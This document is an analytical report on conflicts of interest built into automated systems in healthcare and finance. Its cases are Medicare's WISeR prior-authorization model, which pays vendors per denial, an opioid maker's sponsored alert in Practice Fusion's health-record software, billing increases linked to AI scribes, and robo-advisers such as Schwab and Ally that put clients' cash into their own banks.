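CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the payment for each qualifying denial of a request:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area receives the service. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's existing contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It is meant to keep the new companies from earning money from savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier depends on how accurate and prompt the company's decisions are.

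If the benchmark is $4,000 and the discount is 10%, a company with a good quality score earns $900 for each denial and nothing for an approval.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment per denial | Denials needed to earn $900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $900 | 1,000 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $855 | 1,053 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $810 | 1,112 |

A company whose score falls from the top band to the bottom can make up the loss by issuing about 11% more denials that nobody overturns. CMS can also withhold payments, demand a plan to fix the problems or remove a company from the model, but these stronger sanctions are not automatic.

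According to DLA Piper (2026), CMS holds that the companies have an incentive to make the right decision the first time, not to deny requests. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* gives the reasoning. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of each new review but receives only one payment per patient for a given service. It loses that payment if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or if someone wins an appeal after Medicare denies the claim.

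How well this works depends on how many doctors persist. Suppose each further review costs the company $50. Compared with approving a request at once, wrongly refusing it leaves the company $50 worse off if the doctor successfully resubmits and $900 better off if the doctor gives up. The company therefore gains from wrongful refusals unless about 95% of doctors successfully resubmit. A request sent more than 120 days after the first decision counts as a new one, so approving it does not appear to cancel the payment for the original refusal.

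The exemption programme creates a further conflict. From July 2026, doctors can skip review if they have submitted at least ten requests and the company has approved at least 90% of them. The company earns nothing from requests by exempt doctors, yet its own decisions determine who qualifies. A doctor with ten requests stays under review if the company refuses two of them. However, companies may set a lower threshold but not a higher one, and exempting a doctor saves them the cost of reviewing her requests.

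In Medicare Advantage, the government pays the insurer a fixed amount, so the insurer gains financially when it denies care. In WISeR, the government's contract pays for denials. The companies that normally process traditional Medicare's claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, not paid for denials, according to Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

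### WISeR's first months

Much of what is known about WISeR's results comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. According to EFF, two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited for a decision on spinal procedures.

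CMS noticed some of these problems early. Between January and March it wrote to four of the six companies, according to Hanson. It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and Zyter, in Arizona, that doctors and patients had received no letters. It told Virtix, in Washington, that doctors' complaints described "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start-up schedule and said its clinical reviews were unaffected.

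Many of the delays look like the result of a rushed launch. A month before the start, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. A company trying to deny as many requests as possible would not have done that. But delay can discourage doctors from pursuing a request, and the penalty for it is small.

The denial figures don't measure how many refusals were wrong. CMS selected these services because it suspected waste, so a high denial rate may be partly justified, and some refusals may have been for missing paperwork. The 2025 denial rates that CMS uses for the discount are an imperfect baseline because they cover all claims for a service, including those that nobody examined closely. To find out how many refusals were wrong, clinicians with no stake in the result would have to re-examine a sample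 of denials. They would also have to re-examine a sample of approvals to see whether the companies missed the waste they were hired to find.

The evidence on waiting times is better. Washington's hospital association surveyed 16 of the state's hospitals in April and found that approval alone now took four to eight weeks, for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. The association's members lose income when Medicare refuses a claim. Hanson found no proof in CMS's letters that patients had lost necessary care. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, acknowledges that paying per service can encourage unnecessary treatment but concludes that WISeR has so far delayed critical care instead of reducing waste.

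Congress has come close to stopping the WISeR model. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted unanimously to bar spending on WISeR, according to Fierce Healthcare's *House Appropriations Committee takes aim at CMS' WISeR pilot*. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against a separate attempt at repeal. Congress's later stopgap spending law left out the House committee's ban, according to the hospital finance association HFMA. WISeR was still running in early December, and that law was due to expire on December 11. CMS has said that it may add more companies, regions and services, and an internal planning document from 2025 lists cancer treatment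 and air ambulances among the possibilities.

### What a human reviewer can change

Medicare's rule, the state laws and WISeR all rely on a clinician to catch the software's mistakes. A clinician can do so by noticing, for example, that a patient's wound has become infected since the forecast. But she needs time to read the file and the freedom to disagree with the software's output.

KFF Health News points to reporting by ProPublica and others that some insurers used algorithms to deny claims rapidly, apparently with little human review. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using a program called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the program speeds up payment and does not deny anyone care, because it runs after treatment. PxDx only matches procedures with diagnoses, so the 1.2-second average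 is a poor guide to how long a doctor spends on a nursing-home patient's notes.

Regulators could estimate review times from the number of clinicians each company employs. The two WISeR companies' 20,000 denials come to about 330 per working day. Reviewing them would take ten full-time clinicians at 15 minutes per denial, or one at a minute per denial. If each company had two full-time clinicians for this work, they could have spent at most about six minutes on the average denial.

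It would also help to know how often reviewers overrule the software, but Medicare's rule does not require plans to report this. A low rate would be hard to interpret, because reviewers who agree with the software 98% of the time may be deferring to it, or the software may usually be right. An auditor could tell which by adding test cases in which the recommendation is clearly wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. The closest real evidence is UnitedHealthcare's 2021 test of automatic approvals, in which reviewers denied more requests, though the added denials may have been correct.

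Review by a clinician is also cheap compared with what a denial can save, as CVS's internal estimates showed. A legal requirement that adds a few minutes of a doctor's time won't make many denials unprofitable, and it leaves in place any pressure from managers, such as naviHealth's alleged 1% target.

### Rules on reviewers' pay

Some older rules limit the incentives of those who review requests for care. Federal rules forbid Medicaid's private plans to set reviewers' pay in a way that encourages denials of necessary care, whether the reviewers are people or companies. Employer health plans may not base a reviewer's hiring, pay or promotion on how likely she is to support a denial. These rules apply whether or not the reviewer uses software.

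WISeR would be hard to reconcile with the Medicaid rule. CMS could answer that it pays companies only for refusing care that Medicare doesn't cover, but in practice a company is paid when nobody overturns its refusal, even if the refusal was wrong.

Bans on rewarding denials have gaps too. A coordinator who must keep patients' stays close to the forecast length cannot deny coverage herself, so a ban limited to denials might not apply to her target. The ban would also have to cover targets for length of stay and for how often staff refer cases to doctors. Even then, it would not change the financial position of a Medicare Advantage plan, which keeps its monthly payment however it pays its reviewers.

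CMS could remove the reward in WISeR by paying companies for the cost of their reviews, as it pays its regular contractors. The companies would gain nothing from a wrongful denial, but they would have less reason to look hard for waste. Or CMS could keep the reward and charge a penalty for each denial that a doctor or patient overturns. With the figures above, if 80% of wrongful denials led to a successful challenge, a penalty of $175 would cancel the company's expected gain. If only 18% did, the share of skilled nursing denials that patients and providers appealed in June 2024, the penalty would have to be about $4,050.

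Penalties based on random audits would not depend on who has the strength to appeal. CMS already plans regular audits of the companies' decisions, but under the current formula even a company with the worst quality score loses only a tenth of its payments.

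## Hospital and clinic software that serves other interests

Patients generally expect an insurer to watch its costs, but they expect the software in their doctor's office to support their care, so a conflict of interest there is harder to notice. Software from the company Practice Fusion prompted doctors to consider addictive painkillers, and a manufacturer of those painkillers had paid for the prompt. Hospitals also have commercial interests, which could influence the software that writes their notes, forecasts discharges and answers patients' questions.

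### An alert that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion gave tens of thousands of doctors and other providers free electronic health record software, which clinics use to keep patients' notes. Part of its income came from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts that appear on the doctor's screen during a visit and suggest a test, an assessment or paperwork that fits the patient's record. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), Practice Fusion admitted soliciting one such payment from a manufacturer of extended-release opioids, which carry a greater risk of overdose than immediate-release ones. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer.

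The two companies first discussed using the software to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioid treatment, including whether they had a history of substance abuse, but dropped the idea. By March 2015 the manufacturer was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion proposed an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids or who took immediate-release ones. Its staff estimated that the alert would bring the manufacturer 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. One employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and talk the client through it instead.

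Under a contract that took effect in March 2016, the manufacturer agreed to pay $959,700, of which $815,100 was for work on the alert and the rest for an analysis of past records. The contract also stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage doctors to prescribe the manufacturer's products.

The finished design had three steps:

1. The first alert encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
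2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, a second alert suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. A third alert called for a follow-up plan and offered a drop-down menu to fill it in.

The menu gave equal prominence to nine entries, including physical therapy, surgery and referral to a specialist. One entry was opioid therapy, with extended-release drugs named in brackets. The manufacturer's marketing staff had asked for that mention. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience with these drugs, approved it.

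Nothing on the menu was false, and the companies had planned the project as "non branded", so a doctor had little reason to suspect a sponsor. Two weeks after the contract took effect, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to prefer other treatments to opioids for chronic pain and, if they did prescribe an opioid, to start with an immediate-release one. Staff at both companies read this advice while designing the alert but left it out, which biased the menu. The alert can therefore be checked against the guidelines, whereas most accusations of disloyalty have no such baseline.

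The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times, at a cost of less than half a cent per appearance. In December 2016 Practice Fusion told the manufacturer that doctors were shifting towards extended-release opioids. Its own figures also showed that these drugs had the worst record of the treatments it compared. Only 39% of patients who took them reported less pain afterwards, though patients with pain that was hardest to treat may have been more likely to receive them. A lawyer for the manufacturer considered pausing the alert, but it stayed in use for more than two years.

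Practice Fusion admitted that the alerts led to additional prescriptions. The evidence given is that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That comparison is weak by itself, because two of the three alerts appeared only for patients in pain, whose doctors would prescribe more painkillers anyway. The *Statement of Facts* establishes that the sponsor's interest changed the advice, but it does not measure the harm to individual patients or identify any who became addicted or died.

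Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. The total included a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeiture of nearly $1 million and civil settlements of about $118.6 million. The civil settlements also covered claims about thirteen other sponsored alerts and claims that the company had misrepresented what its software could do. Those claims remain allegations, apart from what the company admitted in the criminal case.

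The agreement required an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. Prosecutors later alleged that Practice Fusion had failed to replace this overseer after it resigned and had not given it enough access to information and witnesses. The company denied this but paid a $200,000 fine and accepted eleven more weeks under the agreement (U.S. Department of Justice, *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*, 2022).

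Prosecutors relied on the Anti-Kickback Statute, which forbids companies to take payment for recommending products that federal health programmes pay for. A hospital that adjusts its software to raise its own income takes no outside payment, so the statute would probably not apply. A system that has learned its bias from revenue data is also harder to investigate than the alert, which followed fixed rules that an investigator could read.

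### Note-taking software and the bill

Hospitals and clinics have rapidly adopted AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the doctor's notes. The notes are both a medical record and the justification for the bill. US doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels, and a visit that involves more complex decisions or takes longer earns more. A scribe that writes down more of what happened can raise the price of a visit without changing the care.

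*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.2 million visits at the University of California San Francisco's health system between January 2023 and April 2025. It compared changes in billing among 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe with changes among 867 who did not. Medicare prices a doctor's work in points called relative value units. Adopters billed 1.81 more of these units a week, worth $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare's 2025 rates.

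Weekly billing rose 5.8%, and adopters also saw 2.8% more patients, according to UCSF. Roughly half of the extra billing therefore came from extra visits, and each visit brought in about 3% more, or about $1.30. If a visit billed one level higher pays $40 more, moving one visit in 30 up a level would be enough to produce that increase.

The comparison is better than most because the two groups' billing had followed similar paths before adoption. But doctors chose whether to use a scribe, and those who expected to benefit may have adopted it first. Insurers did not deny a larger share of the adopters' claims, which is consistent with either accurate notes or overcharging that insurers missed. Holmgren and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is correct.

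Other reported gains are larger. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a research group, found that one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month (reported in Bruce, 2026, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*). That is about four times the San Francisco figure. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race*, cite an 11% rise in doctors' billed work at Riverside Health in Virginia and a rise from 3.0 to 4.1 recorded diagnoses per visit at Texas Oncology. The Riverside figure comes from the scribe vendor's website, and the vendor has a reason to publicise its most profitable customers.

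Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* covers six large health systems from 2018 to 2024. The share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. At one system, the share for new patients was 80% by 2024. These figures are weak evidence that scribes caused the rise, because adoption sped up only towards the end of the period, new rules in 2021 changed how doctors choose a level, and the analysis has no comparison group. In earlier national data from Trilliant, the share of established patients' office visits billed at the second-highest level had already risen from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023.

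Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because it would take some kind of conspiracy across unrelated health systems. That may be right, but software can give several hospitals the same bias towards higher bills without anyone agreeing to it, if the companies selling the software compete on how much revenue it brings in.

### Fuller records or inflated charges

Insurers have produced the largest estimates. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, found that a sharp increase in patients recorded as having complex conditions appeared to add $942 million to its members' costs from 2023 to 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses, which are conditions other than the main reason for treatment. HFMA's *AI coding drives a multibillion-dollar spending increase*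 (2026) reports that the federation's data partner had earlier attributed $2.3 billion over three years to hospitals' AI-enabled coding.

One of the federation's examples is anaemia after major bowel surgery. A program can scan the patient's blood tests, find one low value and suggest the diagnosis, which may move the claim into a higher-paying category. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports that many maternity patients whose records contained a similar added diagnosis never received a transfusion or other appropriate treatment. The mismatch contributed to about $22 million in extra spending from 2023 to 2024.

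However, the $942 million measures the growth in complex diagnoses, and the link to AI is an inference because insurance claims do not normally show whether software suggested a diagnosis. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls assertions of such a link "unsubstantiated" and points to an ageing population and hospitals' legal duty to bill accurately. LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) reports that companies selling billing tools blame the billing system itself.

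Insurers and providers may disagree less in private. Axios reported that both sides in the Peterson institute's working group accepted that coding intensity, meaning how complex patients look on their bills, had risen. In a briefing by Advisory Board (2026), the institute's director, Caroline Pearson, summarised the private view of investors, insurers and providers as "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity".

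An AI scribe can also raise charges by making records more complete. Dai and colleagues note that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how hard a decision was. A scribe that corrects this produces a more accurate note, and the insurer pays more for the same care. Nobody has lied, but the patient benefits only if the more complete note also leads to better treatment.

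A scribe's recordings make it possible to check whether the software favors the hospital. If the hospital keeps them, auditors could compare a random sample with the signed notes, as Dai and colleagues recommend. Clinicians with no stake in the bill could then decide the right billing level for each visit. If the software added unsupported diagnoses far more often than it missed real ones, the hospital's interest would be a likely explanation.

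The main cost falls on whoever pays. GAO, Congress's audit agency, lists the possible payers as insurers, employers, patients or taxpayers. A patient who has not yet met her deductible might pay the whole difference. But doctors at six health systems reported less burnout after 30 days with a scribe (38.8%, down from 51.9%), and patients may benefit from a doctor who isn't typing. A nationwide study led by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health is intended to fill some of the gaps in the evidence on spending.

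Insurers have begun cutting payments without waiting for the results. In October 2025 Cigna began paying for many high-level visits at one level lower unless the notes clearly supported the higher one. Such programmes cut the payment by about $50 per visit on average, according to Advisory Board. In Medicare Advantage, however, the extra diagnoses can raise what Medicare pays the insurer, so the hospital's software can benefit both the hospital and the insurer at taxpayers' expense.

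### Discharge forecasts and patient-facing agents

The research on scribes measures billing, so it can't show whether other hospital software favours the hospital. The conflict of interest is clear for tools that forecast discharge dates and chat agents that answer patients, but there is no evidence that it changes what the software does.

Traditional Medicare pays hospitals a set amount per stay, which depends on the patient's diagnoses. If each day costs the hospital $1,500, it saves that amount by sending the patient home a day early. A forecast that underestimates the length of stay could encourage early discharge, but a forecast could also help staff plan the discharge, as UnitedHealth says of nH Predict. To tell which is happening, researchers would need an independent clinician's view of when each patient was ready to leave, and would have to find out whether managers treated the forecast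 as a target.

An agent that talks to patients could also steer them toward services that profit the hospital. Suppose a man with knee pain asks a hospital's chat agent what to do. The hospital earns more if the agent books him with a hospital surgeon than if it recommends exercises or a cheaper clinic nearby. The referral may still suit him, because the surgeon can see his records. Researchers could test for bias by running the agent with and without the hospital's instructions and comparing how often it recommends the hospital's own services.

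### Insurers' software against hospitals' software

Insurers use AI to review requests for coverage, and hospitals use it to write those requests and appeal refusals. Michelle Mello and three colleagues at Stanford described this contest in *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review* (*Health Affairs*, January 2026). Their analysis covered 21 tools, according to BenefitsPRO (2026).

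Mello and colleagues worry most that cheaper reviews could speed up a process that already produces many wrongful denials. Many insurers do not document how accurate their models are or test them for bias, according to Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*. Mello told KFF Health News that AI trained on past decisions could "replicate a bad human system", though she also sees "real positives". These include automatic approvals, more complete requests and easier appeals, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*.

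Software that lowers the cost of reviews and appeals can give insurers and hospitals reason to dispute more payments. For example, if an insurer's review costs $60 in staff time and has a 10% chance of avoiding a $400 payment, the expected saving is only $40, so the insurer lets the request through. If software cuts the cost of a review to $5, reviewing becomes worthwhile. Similarly, a hospital with an even chance of winning back $100 would appeal if it cost $5 but not if it cost $60. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) describes a January 2026 workshop whose participants included health systems, insurers and federal agencies. Organisations reported more transactions and higher costs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs*.

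Whether any of this software helps the patient depends on the dispute.

| Dispute | Insurer's interest | Hospital's interest | Patient's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nursing-home place after a hospital stay | Avoid paying for it | Free the bed | Get the right care soon |
| Payment for treatment already given | Avoid paying | Get paid | Avoid the bill |
| A visit billed at too high a level | Pay less | Keep the extra payment | Have an accurate record and bill |
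| A walker from an outside supplier | Avoid paying for it | Little or none | Get the walker |

The hospital's software helps the patient in the first dispute, because a patient waiting for a nursing-home place occupies a bed that the hospital could use for someone else. When the hospital has billed too much, the insurer's software may protect the patient better. For the walker, neither organisation has much reason to appeal on her behalf. A hospital also has no reason to use its appeal tool to argue that she should have stayed there longer, if a longer stay would cost it money.

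Patients could use a chatbot to write their own appeals. Few skilled nursing denials lead to an appeal, but most of those appeals succeed, so making appeals easier could restore a good deal of care. Mello and colleagues raise the possibility that such tools could lower barriers to appealing, but this is not evidence that patients who use them win more often. A patient would also need to know about the denial in time and be well enough to act.

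The US Food and Drug Administration and other bodies review AI devices that doctors and hospitals use, but no central authority does the same for insurers' tools, according to an expert quoted in a news clip from the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026). Yet 84% of the 93 insurers that state regulators surveyed use AI or machine learning, KFF reports. Hospital software that writes appeals or suggests billing codes probably also escapes much of the review by the FDA and other bodies, because it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone.

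### How common sponsored alerts are

Practice Fusion's admissions show that a company can sell influence over clinical advice and keep that advice on doctors' screens for nearly three years, but not how many other companies have done so. The Justice Department described the case as the first criminal action against a health-record company, which could mean that such deals are rare or that few investigators had looked for them. The thirteen other alleged deals suggest that Practice Fusion sold such influence regularly, but a single company under investigation may not be typical of the industry.

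Published cases are also selected by people with their own reasons, since prosecutors pursue the worst conduct they can prove and scribe companies advertise the hospitals where revenue rose most. To estimate how often sponsors influence clinical advice, auditors would have to randomly sample alerts from many companies' software, find out who paid for each one and ask independent clinicians to compare the alerts with clinical guidelines. The inspector general did something similar with insurers' denials, but had the power to demand the files.

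## Robo-advisers and the firm's own products

The firm that runs a robo-adviser owes its clients a duty of loyalty. But many of these firms also sell funds, own banks or collect payments for routing trades, so the portfolio that suits a client best may not be the one that earns the firm the most.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

The client first answers a questionnaire about her goals, when she will need the money and how she feels about losses. The number of questions ranges from a handful to more than a dozen across the 16 US services reviewed in Morningstar's *2025 Robo-Advisor Report*. The software turns her answers into a risk score and uses it to choose a ready-made portfolio. A cautious client might get 40% in stocks and 60% in bonds, while a young one saving for retirement might get 90% in stocks. Most portfolios consist of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold many stocks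 or bonds but trade like a single stock.

The software then keeps the portfolio close to its target. Suppose a client has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and her stocks rise by 30% while the bonds stay flat. Stocks now make up 66% of her $118,000. If the service rebalances whenever a major holding drifts by more than five percentage points, it sells $7,200 of stocks and buys bonds to restore the 60/40 split.

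People at the firm pick the funds, set the mix for each risk level and write the rebalancing rules in advance, and the software applies these choices to every account. Schwab says on its website that its experts select about 50 ETFs for Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, and that a client's answers lead to one of more than 80 variations. A commercial interest can therefore shape every portfolio even if the software works as intended.

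### Where the firm can gain

Schwab charges no advisory fee and lists three other sources of revenue from the service:

- **Funds.** Schwab earns management fees on its own ETFs, and other fund companies pay it for providing services to their shareholders.
- **Cash.** Schwab's bank holds part of each portfolio as a deposit.
- **Trades.** Trading venues pay Schwab for the orders it sends them.

The payments for trades are tiny, but Morningstar warns that they add up and could tempt a firm to promote trading. A firm could increase trading without advising anyone to trade, for example by setting its software to rebalance portfolios when they drift two percentage points from their targets instead of five.

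The questionnaire also determines how much cash a client holds. In Schwab's examples, a 30-year-old who wants growth has 6.9% in cash, a father saving for his children's college costs has 10.5%, and a retired woman living off her portfolio has 15%. A questionnaire that made clients look slightly more cautious than they are would bring the bank larger deposits. An auditor who checked only whether each risk score led to the right portfolio would miss this bias. The SEC did not accuse Schwab of biasing its questionnaire when it announced its case.

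Many clients accept what a robo-adviser proposes. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which investors who had held only stocks kept the default of 50% in stocks when they joined a robo-adviser. First-time users were the least likely to change it. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) also warns that firms may design the sign-up process to sell premium services that clients don't need.

### The duties of advisers and brokers

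Robo-advisers in the United States generally register as investment advisers, so they must eliminate their conflicts of interest or obtain clients' informed consent to them. The SEC can bring a case under section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act for negligence, without proving intent to deceive. But the duty to disclose covers only material conflicts. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 and held that judges must consider all the information available to investors, according to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty*.

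Brokers, who carry out trades and sell investments, follow a separate SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest. When a broker recommends an investment to an ordinary customer, it must not put its own interest ahead of the customer's. It must disclose its conflicts of interest and have written policies to identify and address them. The broker's duty normally ends with the recommendation, while an adviser's duty lasts as long as the relationship.

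One company can be subject to both standards. The law firm Seward & Kissel (2025) describes a case the SEC settled in August 2025 over advice to members of retirement plans. The SEC found that the adviser had violated section 206(2) and that the broker had failed to meet the disclosure and conflict-of-interest requirements of Regulation Best Interest. The adviser gave up about $4.1 million plus interest, and the two firms paid a $750,000 penalty. With a robo-adviser, the same group of companies may choose the portfolio, carry out the trades and hold the cash, so a client may not know which standard covers which step.

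### What Schwab told its clients

From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab kept 6% to 29.4% of each robo-adviser portfolio in cash at its own bank. In its disclosures during that period, the firm attributed the amount to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" and promised that the service would seek "optimal return[s]". It advertised that clients paid no advisory fees and no hidden fees.

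According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that clients would usually earn less because of the cash in their portfolios "even while taking on the same amount of risk". This is damaging because investors normally accept lower returns in exchange for lower risk, and the data suggest that Schwab's clients were giving up returns without becoming safer.

Schwab's cash allocation was public. *Schwab tells the SEC its robo-advisor has a 30 basis-point fee* (Shidler, February 2015) reported that as much as 30% of clients' assets would go to Schwab's bank. Schwab's brochures also disclosed that the bank earned income from the cash, according to Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors*. The SEC charged Schwab over what it told clients about how it had set the amount and what the cash would cost them, not for holding the cash. The same portfolios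 would probably have been lawful if Schwab had explained them candidly.

Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. About $52 million was forfeited profit with interest, and $135 million was a penalty. They also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and advertising. InvestmentNews reported an estimate by Michael Kitces, who co-founded a network for financial planners, that the total equalled all the revenue a robo-adviser would earn on $75 billion of clients' money.

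In a statement on the settlement, Schwab said it was proud of a product that let clients avoid an advisory fee if the firm kept part of their money in cash. It also called cash "a key component of any sound investment strategy". On its website, Schwab argues that cash provides stability and liquidity, and that government insurance protects deposits of up to $250,000. Morningstar agrees that the cash cushioned Schwab's portfolios when markets fell in 2022, but finds that it more often reduces long-term returns.

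The defence of large cash holdings is stronger for some clients than for others. A retiree who lives off her portfolio may well want 15% of it in cash. It is harder to see why a 30-year-old with decades until retirement needs 6.9% in cash, when robo-advisers typically hold no more than 3%. Schwab's portfolios held an average of 13% in cash, by Morningstar's figures, compared with about 7% in ordinary funds with a moderate mix of stocks and bonds.

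### What the cash costs a client

Suppose a client invests $100,000 and the service holds $12,000 of it (12%) in cash that pays 0.1%. The rest of her portfolio has an expected return of 6%. The cash earns her $12 a year, but it would be expected to earn $720 if it were invested like the rest. She gives up an expected $708 a year, nearly three times the $250 she would pay at the typical advisory fee of 0.25%. If the bank earns 3% by lending out her $12,000, it keeps $348 of the interest.

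The $708 is an upper estimate of what the conflict costs her, because she might have held some cash anyway and banks don't always pay so little. Schwab now ties the rate on its robo-adviser's cash to the yield on one of its money-market funds, and that rate was 3.21% from June 2026. The table shows how much these two assumptions affect the estimate.

| Cash counted as excessive | Interest rate on cash | Expected return forgone per year |
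|---|---|---|
| All 12% | 0.1% | $708 |
| All 12% | 3.21% | $335 |
| Only the 9% above a typical 3% | 0.1% | $531 |
| Only the 9% above a typical 3% | 3.21% | $251 |

On the last line, the excess cash costs her about as much as a typical fee. Clients who understood this might reasonably choose either arrangement, but the forgone return, unlike a fee, does not appear on a statement.

These are also expected returns, and cash helps in a bad year. If the client's other investments fell by 20%, holding $12,000 in cash at 0.1% would leave her $2,412 better off than investing it with the rest. The Robo Report (2022), which tracks robo-advisers' performance, estimated that Schwab's high cash holdings had cost investors more than $500 million in growth over six years. Stock markets mostly rose in those years, which makes any cash holding look expensive in hindsight. To isolate the effect of Schwab's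 financial interest, an analyst would have to compare its portfolios with equally risky ones designed by someone with no bank to supply with deposits.

### Ally Invest's default account

A case from March 2026 closely resembles Schwab's. Ally Invest offered a robo-adviser account that charged no advisory fee and kept 30% of its assets in cash. From September 2019 to September 2022, Ally Invest recommended this account to new clients by default, and it marketed the account partly to attract novice investors. An outside broker deposited the cash at several banks, including Ally's own, and passed part of the interest to Ally's brokerage arm.

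The SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026) found that Ally had chosen the 30% partly to make up for the missing advisory fee, and did not properly disclose this conflict until August 2025. Ally had also told clients that it based its portfolio management on Modern Portfolio Theory, a standard method of balancing risk and return, but it had applied the theory only to the other 70%. Ally neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid a $500,000 penalty, about $6 for each of its roughly 80,000 advisory clients.

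Ally also sold a version with 2% in cash and a fee of 0.30%. On $100,000 the fee is $300, and the default account holds $28,000 more in cash. The default is the better deal only if the other investments return less than about 1.1 percentage points more than cash ($300 ÷ $28,000). Investors in stocks normally expect a larger gap over the long run. The default was a poor starting point for a novice saving for retirement, though some clients might still prefer it because it is less risky.

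The SEC did not state in its order that any client lost money, and it did not require repayment. Stradley Ronon sees this as a sign that the agency will still pursue undisclosed conflicts without evidence of financial harm. The order is therefore better evidence that Ally's interest influenced the portfolio than that clients were worse off.

Both firms kept cash in their portfolios after settling. Morningstar found that Schwab's portfolios still held between 6% and 30% in cash in January 2025, almost the same range as before. Ally's account still held about 30% in March 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits robo-advisor Ally Invest with $500K fine over cash allocation conflict* (2026). Ally did change its brochure, which now says that it had an incentive to set the cash share "higher than it otherwise would".

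### SoFi and Wahed move clients into their own funds

On 12 April 2019, SoFi Wealth sold other companies' ETFs in about 20,000 client accounts and put the proceeds into two new ETFs from its parent company. The SEC (2021) found that SoFi had not told clients that it preferred its parent's funds. It also had not told them that it was using their money to promote the SoFi brand and to make the new funds more attractive to the market with a large investment on their second day of trading.

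The sales also created taxable gains for more than 15,000 clients, including $772,000 in short-term gains, according to Business Insider's *SoFi to pay $300,000 to settle SEC charges*. The short-term gains averaged about $50 per client, and the tax on them would be smaller. SoFi defended the switch as in clients' long-term interest but credited their accounts to cover the tax they might owe, according to InvestmentNews' *SoFi refunds investors for tax hit caused by proprietary ETFs* (2019). It later paid a $300,000 penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

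The SEC found that in July 2019 Wahed Invest, which offers investments that comply with Islamic law, used about $13 million of its clients' money to launch its own ETF. Wahed had not properly notified the clients beforehand, the SEC found (*SEC Charges Wahed Invest With Misleading Clients*, 2022).

New funds need money to get started, and a robo-adviser can move money from thousands of client accounts into one in a single day. A human adviser would have to go client by client, and some clients would ask why.

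### What the SEC's orders can't show

The SEC's orders are the best available evidence of why a firm built its portfolios as it did, because the SEC can obtain internal documents that clients and researchers never see. Without those documents, outsiders would know that Schwab's portfolios held a lot of cash, but not what the company's own analysis had predicted.

The findings come from settlements, though. Schwab's clients had brought a class action alleging losses of up to $500 million. A federal judge dismissed it in June 2022 because a law limiting securities class actions barred the court from hearing it, so she did not decide whether the cash had harmed them.

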